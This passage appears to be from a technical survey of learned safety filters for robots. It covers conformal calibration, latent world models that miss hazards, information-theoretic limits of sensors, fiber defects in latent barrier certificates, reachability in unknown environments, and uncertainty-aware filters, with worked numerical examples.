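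The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the amount of data. The method divides the accepted chance of a prediction error among the steps of the plan. A 5% chance over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out calibration examples. Conformal prediction also usually assumes that new examples resemble the calibration data, which is doubtful when the planner decides where the robot goes.

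### Smoother corrections and other robots

A filter that switches between two policies can prevent a spill without helping the robot finish its task. For example, the arm may keep trying to lift the bag by the wrong end, with the filter stopping it each time. A barrier function could instead change the arm's movement just enough to keep it safe. However, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that existing latent safety values are poorly suited to this.

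One reason is that the classifier learns from labels that say only "safe" or "failed". Its output is almost constant across the safe states and drops abruptly at the boundary, so the filter cannot determine which of two safe actions is safer. The new training method penalises steep changes between safe and failed examples and requires no extra labels. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a smoother margin also limits how abruptly the safety value can change.

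The other reason is that the critic learns from the fallback policy's actions, although the filter has to rate those of the task policy. The new method trains the critic on equal amounts of both. At run time it samples thousands of possible actions and keeps those that satisfy

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, π(z)) − ε)

where π(z) is the fallback's action, ε is the safety threshold, and α, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the value may fall. The robot carries out the remaining action closest to what the task policy proposed. Rating 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

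On the real arm, each filter ran 60 trials with a policy that sometimes gripped the bag badly:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, while the smooth filter replaced most of them with successful lifts. Sixty trials without a spill are still consistent with a true spill rate of nearly 5%, and this method has no formal guarantee either.

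Other researchers have tried to make one filter work in more situations. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a new failure at run time by showing the filter an image of it. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses one filter for two-armed robots with different bodies. Its networks represent each robot link by link, so they can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

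In simulation, the shared filter reduced collisions with an added obstacle from 64.1% to 39.8% of runs on robots used in training. When each of five robots in turn was left out of training, the left-out robots collided in 49.8% of runs on average. One of the five collided more often with the filter than without it. Some knowledge about safety evidently transfers between robots, but even the robots used in training still hit the obstacle in about 40% of runs, which is far from safe.

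### When an image does not show the danger

These filters can work only if the latent state contains whatever determines safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when it does not. Unlike a POMDP, whose designer lists the possible hidden states, a world model derives its states from recorded observations, so they may omit a quantity that the sensors never measured.

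Kim and colleagues distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether a failure is happening now. For example, an ordinary image does not show whether a pan of wax is too hot. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens, but the model cannot predict it from the observations. For example, a camera can detect spilled rice but not whether an opaque bottle contains rice.

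An estimation gap can cause a filter to choose the unsafe action. In one simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. In ordinary images, it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. A filter that also received heat images drove it off in time.

In the real-world version, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The task policy held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent a failure. A filter that received both ordinary and thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. One that received only ordinary images let the wax overheat in 17 of 20.

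The image-only filter often intervened early, while the wax was well below the limit, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned the effect of lifting the pan. When Kim and colleagues gave it the actions from a recorded lift, it predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. Across the test recordings, it wrongly predicted a failure in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with heat images. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is no safer than leaving it, training does not favour lifting.

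To measure an estimation gap, the researchers calculate how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) / H(Y), where I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. In practice, a simple classifier is trained on the encoder's output, and its errors are used to estimate a lower bound on the ratio, since a better classifier might extract more information.

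The classifier scored 0.22 with ordinary images of the wax and 0.80 with heat images. Its accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, but accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If nine images in ten show safe wax, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time without using the image.

### Learning from a sensor the robot will not have

A heat camera on the robot would supply the missing temperature information, but using one only during training also helped. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received ordinary images and had to reconstruct the heat images as well. Walking robots are trained similarly, with a simulator supplying information that the real robot will lack. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only ordinary images.

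The filter still could not measure the temperature. Its encoder scored 0.15 for information about safety, no better than before, and the filter lifted the pan at erratic temperatures. On the heat camera's brightness scale, where failure begins at 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 ± 0.21, compared with 0.70 ± 0.07 for the filter with heat images. With the extra training, the model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how close the wax was to the limit. The filter succeeded because it usually acted early. It might act too late if a hotter plate heated the wax faster without changing how the wax looked.

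### Predicting a spill

In the test of prediction gaps, an arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. One world model received only images, and another also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. The filter predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions and stopped the arm if the predicted probability of a spill was too high at any point. It did not use a learned safety value.

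Kim and colleagues first turned off the filter and let a policy spill rice from a full bottle 50 times. The image-only model had estimated less than a 20% chance of spilling for more than half of the action sequences that caused spills, compared with only one sequence for the model with touch.

The information measure misses this problem. Images of the rice task scored 0.96, because spilled rice is easy to see. To measure the prediction gap, the researchers gave each model three recorded steps, let it predict the next 16 without further observations, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Both models were right about 98% of the time, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. An overall score can therefore hide a gap that affects only the few moments when the contents of the bottle matter.

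The researchers dealt with the gap by calibrating the filter's threshold on the 50 spills, accepting a 12% chance of letting a new one through. Conformal prediction then puts the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. The image-only filter had to stop the arm whenever the predicted probability reached 2%. The filter with touch could wait until 24%. Each then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

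| Filter | Poured from full bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 14% | 18% |
| Images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let spills through at close to the accepted rate. But the image-only filter allowed harmless pours hardly more often than harmful ones, so it barely distinguished full bottles from empty ones. It kept spills down by refusing most pours. A robot that spills one full bottle in seven is still not very safe, and lowering the accepted rate would mean refusing even more harmless pours. With 50 calibration spills, the lowest rate this method can guarantee is about 2%.

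### When the encoder discards the danger

A camera can also record a hazard that the encoder then leaves out. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a planner pushing a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state did not retain it. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A filter using that latent state never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair.

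Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the filter made the right decision for both scenes in 10% of pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter did so in 86% of pairs.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter with the separate encoder rejected 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% and 32% for the other two. With this filter, the ball reached the goal in 72% of runs where that was possible, as often as with no filter, compared with 39% and 32% for the others. However, it allowed collisions with the walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or fewer for the others. All these results come from a single simulated maze.

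The 2% limit is an average over every kind of danger. Of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block, the filter using the world model's latent state accepted 15%, and the one with the separate encoder accepted 3%. A filter can therefore meet its calibrated limit while performing much worse against a hazard that its latent state omits. A separate encoder can recover such a hazard from the image, but it cannot recover what the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

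## When can no monitor detect the danger?

A robot's sensors limit how well any policy that depends on them can perform, regardless of the policy's network size or training time, because they do not record everything. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate this limit from how well the robot could perform without its sensors and how much information the sensors provide about the state.

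### The best score a sensor allows

Take a task with one decision and a reward between 0 and 1. Let q be the best expected reward from an action chosen in advance, without a sensor reading. Let I be the mutual information between the reading and the state, which is the amount by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. The best expected reward of any policy is at most the largest p that satisfies

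p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The proof compares the real task with an imaginary one in which the readings are independent of the state. No policy can score higher than q in the imaginary task, and I measures how much the two tasks differ. If I is zero, p cannot exceed q.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the left or the right lane with equal probability, and a car receives a reward of 1 for choosing the clear lane. Without a sensor, q is 0.5. With a sensor that identifies the blocked lane 80% of the time, I = 0.193 and the inequality holds up to p = 0.8. The car can reach 0.8 by always choosing the lane the sensor indicates is clear, so a more complex network would not do better.

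For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last step and add the most that each further reading could contribute. In their lava example, a robot moves left or right along a row of five cells: ordinary, ordinary, goal, ordinary, lava. It is equally likely to start in any cell except the lava, and once it reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there. At each of five steps, it earns 1 at the goal, 0.1 in an ordinary cell and nothing in the lava.

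Suppose the robot's position sensor returns a random cell every time. The robot can still move left, then right, then right again. From cell 4, the first move takes it to the goal. From cells 1 and 2, the first move leaves it in cell 1, against the wall, and the next two take it to the goal. The table compares the reward from this fixed sequence with the reward of a robot that always knows its cell:

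| Starting cell | Fixed sequence | Position known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 (goal) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average | 3.425 | 4.1 |

The calculated limit for the useless sensor is 3.5, so no policy could beat the fixed sequence by more than 0.075. The robot also never enters the lava, although it can never tell whether lava is next to it, so a danger that no monitor can detect may still be avoidable.

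In other tasks the sensor matters more. Majumdar and colleagues simulated a robot that uses a depth sensor to choose one of ten preset paths past six randomly placed obstacles. With five sensor rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (a limit calculated with 95% confidence). A trained network with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. More training could not bring a five-ray policy up to 86%, but this result depends on an accurate model of the sensor's noise.

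The limit can also be too generous because it measures the sensor's information over the states the robot would reach without feedback. A good controller keeps the state in a narrow range, where readings provide less new information. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, therefore look for a cost that is consistent with the information available at that cost. They tested this on a simulated car that follows a figure of eight using noisy position readings. At low noise, their lower limit was about 10% of a standard controller's cost, which leaves much doubt about how good a controller could be. The same calculation with the uncontrolled states gave a negative limit, which is useless because costs are never negative.

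### When two states look alike

Limits on average reward do not show how often a safety filter must make mistakes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for the filter itself. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Then

false acceptance rate + false refusal rate + δ ≥ 1

The first rate applies in the unsafe state and the second in the safe one. The distance δ is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any event the filter could observe. It runs from 0, when the states look identical, to 1, when the filter can always tell them apart. The result follows because the filter's chance of accepting the action can differ between the two states by at most δ.

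Until a wheel touches the next patch of floor, the collapse robot's joint readings are the same whether or not the patch will hold, so δ is zero. A filter that lets the robot drive onto weak floor at most 1% of the time must therefore also stop it before firm floor at least 99% of the time.

For the lane sensor that is right 80% of the time, δ is 0.6. A filter that follows the sensor makes each kind of error 20% of the time, so the two error rates and δ add up to exactly 1. To cut false acceptances to 1% with a single reading, the filter would have to ignore 19 of every 20 "clear" readings, and it would then refuse 96% of safe lane changes. Further independent readings raise δ, but only if the sensor responds differently to the two states. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) proves that sensor noise limits performance even for a decision rule with unlimited capacity, so a larger network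 cannot remove this limit.

Wan and colleagues point out that a system can still be safe without resolving the ambiguity. A designer may be able to prove in advance that the dangerous state never arises. The filter can allow only actions that are safe in both states, like the fixed sequence in the lava example, or hand over to a fallback that the designer has already shown to be safe.

### A perfect model that misses the failure

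An encoder can make two states look alike even when the sensors distinguish them. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how bad this can be with a system of two variables. With one choice of constants, it is

ẋ₁ = u
ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂

The true safety margin is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the system is safe while h ≥ 0. The encoder keeps only x₁, so the latent state is z = x₁. The latent model, ż = u, is exact because x₂ does not affect x₁.

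In two example runs, the controller does nothing and x₁ starts at 0. In run A, x₂ also starts at 0 and stays there. In run B, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially.

| Time | z in both runs | Model error in both runs | h in run A | h in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −19.2 |

Run B becomes unsafe after about three seconds. A monitor that works from the history of z and u has the same input in both runs, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither. This holds for a recurrent network with unlimited memory, and for a check on the model's prediction errors, which are zero throughout. Calibration does not help, since it only moves the alarm threshold.

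The same thing happens with a cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 m to either side. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or speed. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and turning rate can therefore predict the pole perfectly while discarding the cart's position, which determines safety. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories in which the cart ran off opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9.0 seconds in the other.

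### What makes the failure unavoidable

A certificate, in this setting, is a function of z that never exceeds the true margin h in any state the system can reach. If the certificate is zero or more, the system is safe. The two-variable system has no certificate, because the discarded variable meets three conditions:

- It is unobservable: it leaves no trace in the latent state, now or later.
- It is unstable: it grows unless something corrects it.
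- Safety falls without bound as it grows.

The third condition matters as much as the others. If the margin is instead h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂), the hidden variable can reduce it by at most 0.5, because tanh never exceeds 1. Then 0.5 − z is a valid certificate. A filter that keeps z at or below 0.5 guarantees safety, although x₂ still grows and no monitor can measure it. The certificate is conservative because it also rules out safe states in which z is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is small.

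Memory can help if x₂ has a small effect on the measurements. Suppose the first equation becomes ẋ₁ = u + cx₂. A controller with memory can then compute x₂ as (ż − u)/c. But if c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate ż becomes an error of 1 in x₂, so memory may be of little use when the effect is this small and the sensors are noisy.

If the hidden variable is stable, it stays within a limited range, and the question becomes how much safety can vary over that range.

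### What a latent guarantee is worth

The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to z. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state in each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest drop in true safety from that state to any reachable state in the fiber. The defect is zero if all states in the fiber are equally safe, even if the encoder has discarded other information about them.

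Their theorem concerns a barrier function φ(z) that the filter enforces on the latent model and that never exceeds the true margin at the reference state. If the system starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −Lγ/α − D̄

Here D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The other margin, Lγ/α, covers errors in the latent model and comes from an earlier paper, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025). The model can be wrong by up to γ about how fast the latent state changes, and L is the steepest slope of φ, so φ can fall up to Lγ faster than the model predicts. The barrier condition requires φ to change at a rate of at least −αφ under the model. Once φ has dropped to −Lγ/α, that minimum rate is Lγ, which is enough to cancel the error and stop the fall.

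The theorem alone allows the true margin to be negative. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier function and check that the filter can still enforce it.

A stable version of the two-variable system shows how large the defect can be. Let the second equation be ẋ₂ = x₁ − ax₂, hold x₁ at 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. With φ = 1 − z, the latent margin is always 0.5:

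| Decay rate a | Highest x₂ | Fiber defect | Worst true margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Stability makes the defect finite here, but not necessarily small enough.

More generally, the defect is finite if the hidden variables start within a bounded range, receive a bounded push from the rest of the system, and would converge from different starting values, and if safety changes at a limited rate as they vary. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues find a condition that almost exactly separates finite from infinite defects. A safety certificate requires less than what control engineers call detectability, which means that every hidden motion dies away by itself. A hidden motion may grow, provided the safety margin does not depend on it. A designer who knows the equations can check this before training a policy. The result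 assumes that the observable part of the state stays bounded, and it excludes hidden motions that neither grow nor die away.

The model's accuracy does not show how large the defect is. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart and pole. In each pair, they trained one encoder with the extra goal of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. With this goal, average model error was slightly higher, at 1.29 compared with 0.96, but the median estimated defect fell from 0.803 to 0.032. After the researchers subtracted both margins, some usable safe range remained for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra goal, and for none of the 29 plain encoders they could compare.

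All 59 of those controllers kept the cart on the track, so the difference is in what the theorem could guarantee, not in how the carts behaved. The remaining plain encoder let its cart leave the track when the latent barrier function still had a value of 0.26. The margins are estimates from sampled runs, so even the better encoders have no proof of safety.

Uncertainty about the encoder's input causes a similar problem. *From Points to Sets* (2026) checks a latent certificate over every state consistent with the estimate instead of at one point. In a small test, a simulated quadrotor carrying a suspended load passed through a gate without collision in five of five runs with this check and in one of five with the single-point check. Better sensing could shrink this uncertainty but not a fiber, which depends on what the encoder discards.

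### Why training discards what matters

Training a world model to predict its own next latent state does not reward the encoder for keeping variables that the prediction doesn't need. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can reach its best possible score while the encoder discards every unstable direction of motion. Designers usually add a loss term that spreads out the latent states, so that the encoder cannot map everything to a single point. The encoder can still discard the unstable directions, because the stable variables can provide all the required spread.

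To fix this, they have a second network reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder must keep every direction the actions can influence within that time. In a cart-and-pole simulation with camera images, a linear controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials with standard training and in all ten with the new method. However, planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with standard training. The standard encoder had evidently kept some useful information about the pole, but the latent model was too inaccurate for the linear controller.

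A world model trained to reconstruct actions may not represent a hazard that the robot's actions do not move. The world model in the maze study by Mootz and colleagues was trained this way, and its latent state omitted the block, probably because the robot's pushes move the ball but never the block.

### Counting the overlap

Calculating a fiber defect requires the true state, but a robot's logs usually contain only observations, actions and outcomes. For the maze study, Mootz and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs only actions labelled safe or unsafe. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then measure overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

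Suppose a log has 100 safe and 20 unsafe examples in four cells:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 12 |

Cells B, C and D contain 60 of the 100 safe examples, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all three cells to refuse every unsafe example, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe examples in this log. If the designer tolerates the one unsafe example in cell B, the filter can accept that cell and refuse only 30% of the safe examples. A few rare examples can therefore account for much of the overlap.

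The overlap also depends on cell size, because smaller cells separate more examples. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size. However, it does not limit what every filter can achieve, because a trained classifier can distinguish examples within a cell.

The table compares the maze study's three latent states: the world model's ordinary one, the jointly trained one and the separate safety encoder's. The last three rows show what share of safe actions each filter refused when its classifier was calibrated to accept 0.2%, 2% or 20% of unsafe actions:

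| | Ordinary | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the latent state | 192 | 192 | 20 |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused at 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| Safe actions refused at 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Safe actions refused at 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The separate encoder's advantage is greatest when the filter may accept only a small share of unsafe actions, and it disappears when that limit is 20%. The separate encoder's latent state is about a tenth the size of the others, so limited capacity does not explain why the ordinary encoder's latent state lost information about the block.

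The overlap does not explain every refusal. At the 2% setting, the same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it had the exact positions of the ball and the block. Refusals evidently also depend on how easily the classifier can use the information it has.

### What only another sensor can supply

If two states produce the same observation, every encoder maps them to the same latent state. A new encoder can therefore separate only states that produce different observations. In the maze, the camera images showed the block, so better training could recover it. Ordinary images barely revealed the wax temperature, and the encoder could not recover it even when Kim and colleagues added heat images during training.

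To find out whether a robot's encoder or its sensors are the problem, a designer can train a separate encoder on the raw observations with safety labels. If the new encoder distinguishes the dangerous cases, the original one lost the information. If it does not, the sensors may lack the information, or the new encoder may be poor. A limit of the kind Majumdar and colleagues calculate can tell these two explanations apart because it applies to every encoder, but it requires a model of the sensor.

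When the sensors lack the information, the robot may be able to get it by acting, as the four-legged robot does when it presses on a foothold before stepping there.

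## What can a controller do when its model is wrong?

A safety guarantee no longer holds when the map is incomplete, the floor becomes slippery, or the camera images differ from the training data. The controller can plan for the worst case wherever its information is incomplete, which makes it slow, or it can rely on its model until there is evidence that the model is wrong, which may come too late. Most methods combine the two approaches.

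### Driving into unseen space

If a car's sensors reach 12 m and its controller treats all unseen space as possibly occupied, the car must always be able to stop within 12 m. Braking at 3 m/s² from speed v takes v²/6 metres, so the car can drive at up to √72, or about 8.5 m/s. Doubling the sensor range to 24 m raises the limit only to 12 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

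In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) build a general filter on this idea. It records the space the sensors have shown to be free, adds everything else to the failure set, and solves the reachability equation for the states from which the robot can stay in the free space. This safe set grows as the robot sees more, so an out-of-date set is still safe to use, and slow updates only reduce the robot's speed. If the car updates its map every half second, it may travel for half a second before the map includes any new free space, and its maximum safe speed falls from 8.5 to 7.1 m/s.

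The guarantee assumes that nothing else moves, that the sensors make no mistakes within their range, and that the robot knows its own state. The rule therefore protects the car from an unseen wall, but not from something that moves out of the unseen space. Suppose a cyclist just beyond the 12 m sensor range is riding toward the car at 5 m/s. The car brakes from 8.5 m/s as soon as the cyclist comes into range, but they collide one second later, with the car still moving at 5.5 m/s.

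Solving the equation again for every new view takes time. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, instead trained a network to predict the safety value for a four-legged robot from a single laser scan. For training data, they generated 1,000 maps with up to ten round obstacles each and computed the values on a grid. Their model of the robot has only three variables, for position and heading. The filter corrects the speed and turning rate that a planner outputs, and a separate policy moves the legs, so one filter can work with many planners and walking policies. In simulation, a planner that ignored obstacles and headed straight for the goal reached it in 20% of 100 runs without the filter and in 91% with it.

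This filter does not treat hidden space as occupied. The network learned from safety values computed on complete maps, so the value it predicts near a blind corner probably reflects what usually lay behind obstacles in training. The researchers also subtract 0.49 m from every predicted value, a margin large enough for 99% of validation examples according to conformal prediction. Since the safety value never exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle, this margin rules out most gaps narrower than about a metre. The researchers switched it off in narrow corridors. They also had to ignore scan readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot, probably because the training maps contained no walls.

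In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) recompute the safe set whenever a simulated robot discovers an obstacle, and certify each new set before using it. The robot may go only where it could still get back to one of several known safe regions within eight seconds. A network predicts this set, and the computer then simulates about 7,650 recoveries from it. Each simulated path leaves room for the furthest the allowed disturbances could push the robot, which is 0.55 m after eight seconds.

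The test is like Lin and Bansal's sampling test, but it considers 30 nested sets at once and picks the largest that passes. Any of the sets could pass by luck, so the method divides the accepted chance of error among them. If no set passes, the robot uses a smaller one certified in advance. Each update took about 0.74 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for solving the equation exactly.

In tests of the sets certified in advance on 4,000 maps, the robot twice failed to get back in time but never hit an obstacle. The guarantee for the larger sets is looser because it allows a 5% failure rate. Both guarantees require a known bound on the disturbances. The robot can travel up to 8.23 m in eight seconds, so its sensors must also reach at least that far to cover the whole recovery. A robot with a shorter sensor range would need safe regions closer together.

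### When the floor changes

Designers often guess the disturbance bound. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) instead learns it from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty at every state. That range becomes the disturbance bound in the reachability equation. The bound is correct with a chosen probability at any single state, which is a weaker guarantee than being correct throughout a run.

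Rai, Meier and Shih (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, start with a conservative safe set and update it as the robot gathers data about how it moves. Starting cautiously can keep the robot safe while it learns if the initial bound on the dynamics is wide enough and the dynamics don't change. But if the robot walks from carpet onto oil, its current safe set is suddenly too large.

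The filter by Lin and colleagues widens its bound when the robot starts to drift. It calculates where the last two seconds of commands should have taken the robot, measures how far the robot is from that point, and divides by two seconds to get a drift speed. It collects these estimates over another two seconds, drops the highest and lowest 10%, and sets the bound at the average of the rest plus two standard deviations.

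Suppose a robot with no previous drift steps onto a floor where it slides sideways at 0.4 m/s. Under this rule, the bound grows as follows:

| Time since the change | Bound on drift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.03 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.14 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.38 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.46 m/s |

The bound is too small for just over two seconds, so the safety calculation does not account for the real motion during that time. At 2 m/s, the highest speed the filter allows, the robot travels about 4 m before the bound is large enough again.

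The filter still helped a great deal in practice. The researchers laid an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle and tested five combinations of planner and walking policy on a real robot. The robot completed 40 of 50 runs with the filter and 2 of 50 without it. Nine of the ten failed runs with the filter ended in collisions, compared with one collision in 50 runs on a normal floor. The paper lists the delay among the causes of failure and calls it unavoidable.

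A designer can cover the delay before the controller detects a change by making the starting bound wide enough for anything that could happen in that time, but the designer must then decide in advance how bad a change could be. For example, if a car can detect ice only by braking, its bound has to allow for ice until it brakes.

### Shields that learn from catastrophes

Other hazards are isolated events, such as a dog running into the road. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) let a learning agent make each catastrophic mistake once. Their shield records the action and the state in a table, then blocks that action whenever the agent is in that state again. Agents can share the table, so other cars in a fleet can avoid repeating one car's mistake.

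The shield was tested on a grid where some squares occasionally turn to lava. The shielded agent never repeated a mistake and was the only agent that reliably learned the best route. Several of the other agents learned to stay almost still. Ten agents with a shared table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

A table of past catastrophes cannot prevent the first one of each kind, and there may be very many kinds. Suppose 10,000 different events can each cause a fatal accident, and each occurs on one trip in a million. A new fleet meets one of these events about every 100 trips. After a million trips, the table contains about 63% of them, but the fleet still meets one that is not in the table about every 270 trips.

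The method also needs a list of distinct states, but a car never returns to exactly the same position and speed. Someone must also identify the action that made the accident unavoidable, which may have come well before the crash. In the grid, the agents received a code for the arrangement of lava they faced. A real car would have to recognise for itself that a new situation resembles an old accident. A learned classifier could generalise this way, but it might also allow a mistake the table would have blocked.

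### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A safety filter that works from camera images depends on a learned world model, which may predict nonsense outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden region. Given a sequence of actions leading into the region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted image looked ordinary, so checking whether it resembled the training images would not have revealed the error.

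The UNISafe filter checks whether the model has learned what an action will do. Several networks, trained from different starting points, each predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. The filter measures the spread of their combined prediction and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. If every network predicts that a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the result is zero because the predictions are the same, even though the outcome is random. If half confidently predict left and the other half right, the result is large, and the model probably lacks relevant data.

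When this uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter counts the situation as a failure, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ is the classifier for known failures and κ is a positive scaling factor. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot cannot avoid either kind of failure, so the filter can act before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

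In one test, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter ran 1,000 times:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure, which does not separate the networks' disagreement from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often did not finish its task. Seo and colleagues also used the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. The filter let a human operator tilt the arm and work blocks loose, but intervened when erratic movements threatened the tower.

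The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar runs, because no representative sample of unfamiliar situations exists. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it makes the opposite mistake. The threshold also has to be close to correct. In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter rate 57% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% at the calibrated setting.

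Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal simulated a car on a patch of floor where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they all predicted the old speed. Their disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

### Learning from prediction errors

Cao and Bansal instead propose a filter that compares each prediction with what the camera then shows and measures the prediction error as the size of the mismatch in the latent state. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to evaluate the action. When the car reached the fast patch, the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

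Ordinary conformal prediction would set the radius from a fixed set of examples. The adaptive version keeps adjusting it. At each step the radius covers a fraction 1 − αₜ of the errors so far, and after the next observation the method updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and makes the next radius larger, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five.

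This holds whatever causes the errors, even if the floor keeps changing. For these settings, the miss rate over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. After 1,000 steps the difference is at most 1.7 percentage points, but during the first 21 steps every prediction could miss without violating the bound.

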